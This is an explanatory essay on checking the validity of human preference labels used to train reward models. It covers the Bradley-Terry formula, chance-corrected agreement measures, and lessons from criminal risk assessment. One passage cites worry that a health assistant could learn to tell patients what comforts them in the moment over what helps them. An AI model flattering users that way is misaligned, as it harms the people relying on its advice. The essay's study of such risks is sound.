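# Validity checks for human preference labels used in reward modelling

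## What a preference label is and what would make it valid

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one of two AI responses to the same prompt is better than the other. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people called labellers to make large numbers of these judgements. Engineers use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

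Often nobody can say which of two responses was truly better, which makes it hard to tell a good preference label from a bad one. Psychologists, examination boards and people who assess the risk of criminal reoffending have long faced similar problems. They also rely on human judgements that they can't check against an answer key, and they have developed other ways to check them.

### One label, from prompt to trained model

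*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. In the example, a person asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that, as of its last update, the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that the user should check a recent source because political positions change. The label is the person's preference for GPT-4's answer.

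A preference label contains little information. Labellers can often express more than a bare choice. Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets them declare a tie, and the AI company Anthropic's early interface offered an eight-point preference scale with no tie. But Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. The label also omits the reason for the choice. It would be the same whether the PRISM participant liked GPT-4's answer because it had the right name, because it was cautious, or because it was longer. Lambert also points out that the chosen response need only beat the alternative on the screen, so both may be wrong.

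The reward model usually starts life as a language model. Engineers remove the final layer, which predicts words, and substitute one that outputs a single number. To fit those numbers to people's choices they mostly use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let a and b be the scores of responses A and B. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a labeller chooses A:

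P(A chosen over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer (A) a score of 1.5 and the Zuma answer (B) a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the probability that a labeller chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The labeller chose A, so training adjusts the scores to make that choice more probable. If they move to 1.6 and 0.4, the probability rises to 0.77. If the labeller had chosen B, training would have pushed the scores the other way nearly three times as hard, because the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.27.

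The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 0.73. It also doesn't account for whether the labellers are right. If 75 out of 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(75/25), or about 1.10, even if A is the worse response.

In the last stage, engineers train the language model to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution. Training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response and the gap is 1.10, as it was for the 75–25 split, then with τ at 0.5 the trained model writes A nine times for every B. With τ at 0.1, the odds are about 59,000 to one. Real training only approximates this solution, but it can turn a three-quarters majority among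 labellers into a model that almost always writes the response the majority preferred. Direct preference optimisation, an alternative method, uses the same formula but trains the language model on the labels themselves, without a separate reward model.

### Where human labels still count in 2026

Developers can now partly replace human labels with verifiable rewards or AI feedback. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, which is possible for much of mathematics and coding. With AI feedback, a language model compares the responses. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers relied on automatic checks in reinforcement learning because every training prompt had one, so they didn't need a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal.

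Most requests have no such check. Liu and colleagues treat verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF because a correctness check captures little of helpfulness, safety or tone. Developers still use preference data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes separate training for tasks with and without verifiable answers, and uses a reward model trained on pairwise preferences for those without. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes an RLHF stage that combines two collections of human preferences with synthetic safety examples. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", and Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for Gemini's later training.

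Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI feedback used to steer the latest models is unknown. Human labels can also influence a model indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new human labels. It took 75,815 prompts from an older preference dataset, ignored that dataset's labels during training, and used an openly available reward model to score the responses. Any errors that the reward model had learned from its own training labels carried over into those scores.

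### Reliable and wrong

Psychologists also measure qualities that cannot be observed directly, and their terms are useful for preference labels. A construct is the quality that a measurement is meant to capture. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of intelligence, for which an IQ test is an observable but imperfect stand-in. For a preference label, the construct is usually something like helpfulness or harmlessness. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the label as a measure of its construct. A criterion is an outside outcome used to test a score.

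If a bathroom scale always reads 2 kg heavy, a woman who weighs 70 kg will see 72 kg each of the five times she steps on it. The scale is perfectly reliable, and it agrees with her neighbour's scale, which is the same model and has the same fault. Averaging a thousand readings would not remove the error. To detect it, she needs a criterion, such as an iron weight that she knows to be 70 kg.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, makes the same point with the example of a thermometer. It adds that an instrument whose readings vary at random cannot be measuring anything. Preference labels therefore have to be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough.

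Whether the scale's 2 kg error matters depends on how the reading is used. The error cancels if the woman subtracts one reading from the other to find how much weight she has lost since January, but not if a doctor uses her weight to set a drug dose. This is why van der Wal and colleagues note that validity strictly belongs to an interpretation of a measurement in some context, and only loosely to the instrument.

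A reward model uses only the gaps between scores, so an error that raised every response's score equally would do no harm. The dangerous errors favour one kind of response over another. Lambert lists a preference for verbose answers among the known biases in preference data. Labellers who share that bias will agree with one another, but the reward model will still learn to score longer responses higher.

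The most direct evidence against such an error is correlation with an external criterion. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, lists this among the main kinds of evidence for validity, and includes whether a score predicts performance in real use. But the correlation is little help if the criterion's own validity is in doubt. Van der Wal and colleagues describe researchers who checked a measure of bias in language models against the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of human bias whose validity is in dispute.

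Without a criterion, two weaker kinds of evidence remain. Labels should correlate with other signs of the same construct, which psychologists call convergent validity, and should not correlate with unrelated things, which is divergent validity. If helpfulness labels correlate with response length even when the extra words add nothing, the labels are partly measuring something other than helpfulness. Researchers can use both kinds of evidence without knowing which response in a pair was truly better, but they need a view about what helpfulness should relate to, and people can disagree about that.

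### Three situations that share a name

Researchers say that preference labels have "no ground truth", meaning that nobody can establish a correct answer independently of the labels. They use the phrase for situations that differ greatly in how well the labels can be checked.

Some comparisons have a correct answer that is expensive to establish. Suppose a tenant pastes in a sixty-page lease and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent before the year is out. One response says yes, under clause 14, and the other says no, because clause 31 overrides clause 14. A property lawyer could settle the matter in an afternoon, but a labeller with five minutes cannot, and may well choose the response that sounds more confident. The developer can still pay a lawyer to answer a sample of such questions and check the labels against those answers.

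In other cases, the rater has to choose before anyone can know which response is better. Suppose a man with a bad back asks what to do. One response advises rest and assures him that the pain will pass. The other sets out exercises that will be unpleasant for the first fortnight. Which advice is better depends on the state of his back in three months, but he has to rate the responses today. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) worry in *Position* that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Waiting would supply a criterion, but an imperfect one, because the man can follow only one piece of advice and nobody will see how he would have fared on the other.

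Other questions have no single answer that more money or time could reveal. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. One reader may find the fish's optimism charming and another may find it irritating, and neither is mistaken. Questions about values raise the same difficulty with more at stake. One response to whether Kanye West is a good role model might weigh his music against his conduct, while another might simply say no. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that a reader can take a neutral answer to this question as balanced or as evasive.

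*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In this role, a question such as "Which best fits company policy?" has a right answer, the company's, and the company may overrule a labeller who misses it. Labellers may also provide evidence, either about a fact or about what their community believes. Or they may have the authority, like members of a small legislature, to decide how the system should behave.

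The role given to labellers determines which validity checks make sense. Coyne argues that testing labellers against the designers' own answers suits labellers who extend the designers' judgement. Agreement between labellers is informative for that role and when labels serve as evidence about facts, but it is the wrong check when labellers represent a divided public. A 60–40 split over the Kanye responses may accurately measure a population that is itself split 60–40. A developer who has not decided what the labellers are for cannot tell whether low agreement reflects faulty labels or real disagreement in the population.

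### Three assumptions, and three checks from elsewhere

Standard RLHF proceeds as though these questions had answers. Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind it: that the person has a preference, that the task captures that preference, and that combining labels from people who disagree recovers a common signal. They think all three plausibly hold when one response is clearly better, as in the South African president example, but are more doubtful when the criteria are vaguer or the question is about values.

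Labellers must answer even when they have no preference, for instance between two routine greetings. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. When labellers do have a preference, the label may record a different one from the one the task was meant to measure. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each may answer sincerely and consistently, so asking them again a month later would not reveal that their labels measure different constructs.

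Suppose we combine labels from 100 people, of whom 60 strongly prefer blunt answers and 40 strongly prefer gentle ones. The Bradley-Terry fit gives bluntness a modest lead of ln(60/40), about 0.41, which doesn't match any labeller's strong preference. With the penalty weight τ at 0.1, the ideal trained model would write about 58 blunt answers for every gentle one.

Averaging over many labels, which defenders of current practice cite in reply, removes random errors. It doesn't remove a taste for length that most labellers share, just as it didn't remove the 2 kg error on the scale. Nobody can use a larger sample to decide whether the 40 should get gentle answers, either. Liu and colleagues similarly say that before fitting a richer statistical model of disagreement, one has to decide whether the target is an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's.

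Other fields offer three checks that bear on these assumptions. Agreement analysis, standard in psychology, compares the judgements of people who rated the same items independently, usually with a correction for chance. Certification, used in educational testing and criminal risk assessment, requires people to pass a test scored against a key before they start rating. Bias analysis, used in the same two fields, tests whether a score or an answer means the same thing for different groups. Unlike most labelling, criminal risk assessment can eventually be checked against an outcome, which is whether the authorities record a new offence.

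## How criminal risk assessment checks its raters and scores against outcomes

When someone in the United States leaves prison or starts probation, an official called an assessor often estimates how likely that person is to commit another crime. The assessor reads the person's records, often interviews them, and scores items such as prior arrests, work history and drug use. Probation services use the total score to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. In some states, judges may also consider it at sentencing.

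Risk assessors, like preference labellers, turn untidy material into a simple rating, and two careful people may rate the same case differently. With risk assessments, though, researchers can use later arrest records to check whether disagreement between assessors makes their scores less accurate, and whether assessors who agree are right.

### The national guidelines

The CSG Justice Center, a policy organisation that works with state governments, publishes national guidelines for assessing people after conviction. Under these guidelines, new assessors take a course and score one or two practice cases. They then score at least three more, working towards consensus, before they assess real people. Trainers usually supply an expert's "gold standard" ratings for the practice cases. At least once a year, every assessor attends a refresher session and scores another practice case, and their ratings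 must agree well with an expert's. The Center recommends the yearly refresher because assessors drift away from the scoring rules as time passes after training.

The Center also defines good agreement. On ratings such as low, moderate or high, two assessors should give the same answer at least 80% of the time or reach .60 on kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance. On numerical scores, they should reach an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of .60, where 1 means perfect agreement. The Center calls kappa and ICC values of .75 or higher excellent. The 80% rule is weak when most people belong in one category. For example, two assessors who each ticked "low" at random for 90% of cases would agree 82% of the time.

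Agencies should also compare the scores with reoffending among their own population, because none of the above shows that the scores predict anything. They should use a sample of about 500 people and repeat the comparison at least every five years. The Center asks for local evidence because an instrument that worked elsewhere may fail where record-keeping is poor or staff have little training.

One test is whether reoffending rises with each risk level. The other uses a statistic called the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Center calls 0.65 to 0.70 good and anything above that excellent. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a US Justice Department brief,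 quotes a stricter scale on which 0.60 to 0.69 is poor and 0.70 to 0.79 is only fair, so an AUC of 0.72 would be excellent on the Center's scale but fair on this one.

### What disagreement costs

*Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment on Reliability, Predictive Validity, and Return on Investment* (Duwe and Rocque, 2017) cites a 2013 review which found that fewer than 4% of studies evaluating risk instruments had examined agreement between raters. Duwe and Rocque knew of no earlier research on reoffending that had focused on how reliability affects validity.

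Duwe and Rocque studied MnSTARR, an instrument that Minnesota's prison caseworkers had scored by hand since 2013. For people released in 2014, they compared the caseworkers' scores with automated scores for the same people. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two sets of scores ranged from .81 to .94, which is excellent by the usual standard, but the automated scores still predicted reoffending better.

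Duwe and Rocque then divided the men's assessments into five groups to see how well the scores predicted reoffending where agreement was lower. Where the ICC was between .60 and .74, the caseworkers' AUC was .05 below the computer's. This means that of every 100 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the caseworkers put about five more in the wrong order than the computer did. Minnesota releases about 8,000 people from prison each year, and the researchers estimated that, for a population of that size, hand scoring with this level of agreement would produce more than 1,000 extra errors a year. These errors would be either people rated higher-risk who did not reoffend or people rated lower-risk who did.

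They therefore proposed stricter thresholds, under which an ICC below .75 is poor, .75 to .84 is adequate, .85 to .94 is good, and .95 or more is excellent. The Center's minimum of .60 would be well within the poor range.

The study is weaker support for these thresholds than it first appears, because its ICC measures agreement between a caseworker and a computer, whereas the thresholds are for agreement between people. If the computer read the records correctly, a low ICC means that caseworkers made mistakes, which would be expected to harm prediction. Disagreement between two caseworkers about a hard case may be different, since neither has to be careless. Duwe and Rocque call their findings "somewhat preliminary", and Duwe works for the department that developed the instrument.

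Minnesota removed the rater by automating the instrument in November 2016. Zach Hamilton Consulting's *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) 3.0 Revalidation* (2025) covers a third version, which is also fully automated. Duwe and Rocque also recommend items that leave less to interpretation. For example, an assessor could record whether a prisoner had any visitors instead of judging whether the prisoner is a "social isolate". A developer could similarly ask labellers whether a response cites a source instead of whether it is helpful. The labellers would probably agree more often, but they would be answering a narrower question.

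### The psychopathy checklist in the laboratory and in court

Some judgements are harder to turn into a count. The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items, including superficial charm and lack of remorse, which a clinician scores from 0 to 2 after reading the records and interviewing the person. Under research conditions, the ICC for the total score is between .86 and .94, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. Researchers train raters to a common standard and retrain or replace unreliable ones.

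Agreement is often much lower in court. Texas and some other states can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if a court judges them dangerous enough, a procedure called civil commitment. The state and the defence may each hire an expert to score the same person. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini, with colleagues, have studied these pairs of scores since the 2000s. In their first sample, which had 23 people, the ICC was .39.

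A later, larger study, *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Meeks, Turner, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2009), found an ICC of .42 for the PCL-R and .64 for the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgement. Differences between experts' scores often favoured the side that had hired the expert. Palo Alto University reports that, for the same people, PCL-R scores averaged around 24 from state experts and around 18 from defence experts.

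Lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way. To test whether working for one side also affects scores, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, and each expert had a 15-minute meeting with someone posing as a lawyer for that side. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. This happened even though the experts had been offered a two-day workshop on the instruments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

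Both groups read the same files, so their average scores should have been about the same. A difference between the averages revealed this bias without anyone needing to know the offenders' true scores. Asking the experts whether they were biased would have been less useful. *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised Use and Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Evaluations* describes evaluators who tended to accept that others might be biased but not that they themselves might be.

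Evaluators' scores also differ for reasons other than taking sides. Boccaccini, Turner and Murrie (2008), in *Do Some Evaluators Report Consistently Higher or Lower PCL-R Scores Than Others?*, studied 321 offenders and found that some evaluators gave consistently higher scores than others. Ismail and Looman (2018), in *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised*, report that at least 30% of the variation in scores came from differences between evaluators.

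Ismail and Looman also provide the best evidence that low agreement is avoidable. They compared two PCL-R assessments of each of 178 sex offenders in Canadian federal custody, made by staff at different institutions, typically about two years apart. The ICC was .90. The same organisation had trained all the staff, who usually consulted a colleague before settling on a score and were not working for either side of a trial. Among the 96 men who scored 25 or more at the first assessment, however, the ICC fell to .63. Some fall is expected because the ICC drops when the people being compared are more alike, but it still matters because courts need to distinguish between people who score in this range.

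### Who was right when the experts disagreed?

Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, had two independent raters rescore 44 of the cases in which the state's and defence's experts had disagreed. The new raters agreed almost perfectly with each other (ICC = .95), but poorly with the state's experts (.29) and the defence's (.14).

That does not show which group was right. The new raters gave higher scores than the experts did, but they had worked from the same prison files and interviewed nobody, so neither group had any information that was missing from the files.

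Another approach is to compare scores with later behavior. In *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct*, Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues (2012) studied later misconduct among 38 civilly committed offenders whom both state and defense experts had scored. Agreement was again low, with ICCs of .43 to .52, but the two sides' scores predicted misconduct about equally well, with AUCs of around .70.

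These results are compatible because the AUC depends only on how offenders are ranked, while the ICC used here also counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement. If a defence expert gave everyone six points fewer than a state expert would, the ICC would fall but the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. The gap would still matter to a court that compared each score with a fixed cut-off, which is why Boccaccini and colleagues suggest that a score may need to be interpreted differently depending on who assigned it. With 38 people, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy between the sides.

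Raters who agree less with others can still be better predictors. Palo Alto University describes a comparison between trained graduate students, who scored the PCL-R from files, and licensed clinicians, who also held interviews. The clinicians' scores varied more but predicted later violence better. The researchers suggested that experienced clinicians pick up valid signs that students miss, but are also more easily swayed by irrelevant ones. The interviews may also explain some of the advantage. Either way, an organisation that raised agreement by giving its raters less information, or by dropping its more variable raters, could end up with worse predictions.

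### Predictive bias as a regression test

A score may predict reoffending well overall, but its relationship to the criterion, here a later arrest, may still differ between groups. This difference is called predictive bias. The usual test, which goes back to a 1968 paper by Cleary, is to fit one line relating scores to outcomes for everybody and see whether any group systematically departs from it.

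Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, applied the test to an 18-point instrument called the PCRA, which US federal probation officers use to plan supervision and services. Their abstract gives a sample of 34,794 offenders. The main analysis covers 33,074, because they paired each Black offender with a White offender of the same age, sex and type of offence. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the test uses this equation, where p is the probability of arrest:

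ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

The researcher first fits the equation with the score alone, then adds the c term, then the d term. If the score is unbiased, neither addition improves the prediction. If adding c improves it, people with the same score have different arrest rates depending on their group, which is an intercept difference. If adding d improves it, an extra point on the scale predicts a larger increase in arrest risk for one group than for the other, which is a slope difference.

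For arrests of any kind, Skeem and Lowenkamp found no significant difference in slope or intercept between Black and White offenders. For violent arrests, the slopes were alike, but White offenders had a lower intercept. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of a violent arrest by 1.29, while being White multiplied them by 0.83, about the same effect as scoring seven-tenths of a point lower. Among people classed as moderate risk, 14% of White and 16% of Black offenders were later arrested for violence. The score therefore slightly overestimated the risk for White offenders.

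Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude there is little evidence of bias. They counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below .001, because almost any difference is statistically significant in a sample this large. At the more common threshold of .05, the slope and intercept differences for any arrest would also have counted. But the lines for the two groups nearly coincide, so the choice of threshold matters little here. More importantly, the study has no data on agreement between raters for these offenders, although officers must be certified before they use the instrument.

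Black offenders scored 1.1 points higher on average, and two-thirds of that gap came from criminal history. Skeem and Lowenkamp test for bias by checking whether people with the same score are later arrested at the same rate, regardless of race. They do not treat a difference in average scores as bias, because the groups may differ in actual risk.

### The same meaning with different errors

A score can pass Cleary's test and still make more mistakes about one group. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk instrument, using data from Broward County, Florida. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been classed as high risk. The instrument's maker replied that a high-risk classification meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

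Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that both were right. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Suppose an instrument flags 60% of the eventual reoffenders in each group, and that 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. Among 1,000 Black defendants, 510 will reoffend, and the instrument flags 306 of them. It must also flag 204 of the 490 who will not reoffend, or 42%. Among 1,000 White defendants, it must flag 156 of the 610 who will not reoffend, or 26%.

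Chouldechova's general formula is:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the instrument flags as high risk, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different reoffending rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. More training for assessors would not change this. In the Broward data, equalising FPR while keeping PPV equal would have required the instrument to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders.

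Which kind of equality matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they receive longer sentences, false alarms do the most harm to Black defendants who would not have reoffended, whereas a false alarm may benefit someone who is flagged for help finding work. People have to decide which kind of equality to require, though statistics can show the harms of each choice.

### When arrest stands in for offending

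All these tests rely on arrest records, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, a test for predictive bias can produce the wrong result.

Suppose that 30% of people with a score of 8 in one group reoffend, and police catch two-thirds of those reoffenders. In another group, 40% of people with a score of 8 reoffend, and police catch half of them. Both groups have an arrest rate of 20%, so the score passes a test that compares arrest rates, even though the groups reoffend at different rates. A fair score could also fail this test if police caught a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other.

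Skeem and Lowenkamp rely mainly on violent arrests, where police have less discretion than they do with drug or public-order offences. They point out that robbery victims' descriptions of their attackers match the racial breakdown in arrest records, and that surveys in which people report their own offending show similar racial differences for serious crimes. This is good evidence that arrests for violence roughly track who commits it, but weaker evidence that two people with the same score and the same later conduct are equally likely to be arrested, which the test requires. Violent arrest is the better criterion but supplies less data, since only 7% of the sample had a violent arrest, compared with 27% for any arrest.

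A developer who checked preference labels against users' later ratings would have the same problem. If users share the labellers' taste for long or reassuring answers, the labels will predict the ratings well and the developer will not notice the error.

### Which checks need the outcome

Several of these checks require no record of what happened later. Each has a blind spot of its own.

| Check | Compares scores with | Needs the later outcome? | Can miss |
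|---|---|---|---|
| Practice cases and yearly refreshers | An expert's ratings | No | The expert's own errors |
| Percentage agreement, kappa, ICC | Another assessor's ratings | No | Errors that both assessors make |
| Experiment on who is paying, as in Murrie and colleagues | Scores for the same files from experts told something else | No | Biases that affect both groups of experts equally |
| Local validation, AUC | Reoffending | Yes | Offences that never led to an arrest |
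| Cleary's regression test | Reoffending, by group | Yes | Differences in how often police catch each group |
| Error rates by group | Reoffending, by group | Yes | The same differences in policing |

Checks that don't need an outcome still require someone to decide how much agreement is enough. The Center's minimum ICC of .60 is a convention borrowed from the social sciences and epidemiology. Duwe and Rocque could argue for .75 because they had reoffending records and could see that prediction was weaker below that level. A developer can calculate the same coefficient for ratings of AI responses, but usually has no comparable records for setting the threshold.

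## How far labellers agree with one another

The easiest check on preference labels is to give two labellers the same pairs of responses and calculate their percentage agreement, which is how often they make the same choice. This requires no external standard for which response is better, but the result is hard to interpret because two labellers who chose by flipping coins would still agree about half the time.

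### Correcting for chance

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which the risk-assessment guidelines use to allow for chance agreement between two people:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 if two labellers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Cohen calculated chance agreement by assuming that each labeller guesses at their own usual rates. Suppose two labellers compare 1,000 pairs of responses, and each chooses the left-hand response half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. If they agree on 730 pairs, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46.

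Now suppose the same two people judge whether single responses are safe, and each answers "safe" 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they agree on 85% of the responses, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. They agree more often than they did on the pairs, but nearly all of that agreement could come from both answering "safe" most of the time.

In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a model should apply what it remembers about a user's preferences, two people agreed 97.75% of the time on one question about the test materials, but kappa was −.010. Each person gave the same answer for almost every item, so random guessing at the same rates would have produced 97.77% agreement. Their labels provide no evidence that they could agree on the exceptions.

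Some statisticians prefer other corrections for chance. Scale, a company that sells labelled data, describes two. Robert Brennan and Dale Prediger's coefficient assumes that guessers choose every category equally often. Kilem Gwet's assumes that people guess only on hard items, and that hard items are rare when most labels fall in one category. For the safety labels above, Brennan and Prediger's coefficient is .70 and Gwet's is about .82, compared with a kappa of .17. The three coefficients differ only in what they assume about guessing, which nobody can observe from the labels, so a reader needs to know which one a paper used.

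With paired choices, developers can usually balance the labels by shuffling which response appears on the left. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. But kappa still depends on how the analyst records the choices. Suppose two labellers compare a new model with an old one, each prefers the new model on 90% of pairs, and they agree on 85%. Kappa is .70 if the analyst records "left" or "right", but .17 if the analyst records "new" or "old". The .70 shows that the labellers are not choosing sides of the screen at random, but the .17 shows that they barely agree on which pairs the old model did better.

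### Graded answers and missing labels

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which loses information when labellers use a graded scale. For the HelpSteer preference datasets, NVIDIA had labellers choose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". A labeller who answers "Response 1 is better" barely disagrees with one who answers "Response 1 is slightly better". Weighted kappa accounts for this by counting larger disagreements more heavily. With the usual quadratic weights, a gap of three grades counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

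Quadratic weights are less suitable if the developer cares only about which response won. If one labeller finds A slightly better and another finds B slightly better, their grades are close together on the scale, so weighted kappa counts this as a small disagreement. But the two labels contradict each other once the developer reduces the grades to a binary choice.

Cohen designed kappa for two people who label the same items, whereas labelling companies spread the work over a large pool. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, and each pair went to between three and five of them. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Fleiss' kappa for larger groups if everyone labels every item, and Krippendorff's alpha if some labels are missing. Alpha is

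α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between labels for the same item. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. One item can have two labels and another five, all from different people. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For paired choices, it is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For numerical ratings, it is usually the squared difference.

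The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items being scored. Suppose labellers score responses one at a time. Differences between the responses contribute 1.0 to the variance, differences in how harshly labellers score contribute 0.5, and random noise contributes 1.0. The ICC is then 1.0 / 2.5, or .40. Asking labellers to choose between two responses removes the effect of harshness, because a harsh labeller marks both responses down. Without that 0.5, the ICC would be 1.0 / 2.0, or .50.

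### Published figures

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI had labellers compare summaries of Reddit posts. On the comparisons that researchers had labelled most often, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), so the difference may not be real. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons.

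*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The labellers who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test evidently wasn't necessary for this level of agreement, though it was designed to find people who were sensitive to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups.

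Anthropic's researchers report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that they agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they call poor. They had selected the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant.

More recent projects use a wider range of measures. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) covers MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs drawn mainly from real users' requests. *TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating preference data automatically, and *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) tests reward models on tasks that involve images. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) each present a HelpSteer dataset.

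| Source | Whose judgements | Agreement | Removed before the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Labellers with researchers; labellers with one another | 77%; 72% | Comparisons where either person was indifferent |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Training labellers; a separate group | 72.6%; 77.3% | No removals given with the figures |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | Ties and the weakest preferences |
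| *Diverging Preferences*, 2024 | MultiPref labellers | Weighted kappa .268 | No removals given with the figure |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Three to five labellers per pair | Weighted kappa .489 | Nothing |
| The same labels after filtering | The three closest labels per pair | Weighted kappa .878 | Outlying labels, disputed pairs and near-ties |
| *Multimodal RewardBench*, 2025 | Three labellers per pair | 75% "non-disagreement" | No removals given with the figure |
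| *TaP*, 2025 | Human labellers, 300 random samples | Nearly 80% | Cases where an AI labeller gave no valid score |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | The three closest labels per pair | Weighted kappa .890 | Outlying labels and disputed pairs |
| *PairPref*, 2026 | Two people choosing every acceptable reply | 62.0% identical sets | Nothing |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the projects because they measure agreement differently. In *PairPref*, two people counted as agreeing only if they approved exactly the same set of replies, which is harder than making the same choice between two. The share of cases in which three people all agree can also understate how often two of them do. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, three people judged whether each response was correct, and all three agreed on 75% of responses. When three yes-or-no answers are not unanimous, two still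 match, so one of the three possible pairs agrees. The chance that two labellers picked at random from the three agreed was therefore .75 + .25/3, or 83%.

### How filtering raises the figure

The two HelpSteer2 rows show how much data preparation can change measured agreement. Wang and colleagues began with a weighted kappa of .489. It rose to .843 after they kept only the three closest labels for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those were more than two points apart. Leaving out another 22% of pairs, whose average preference rounded to zero, raised it to .878.

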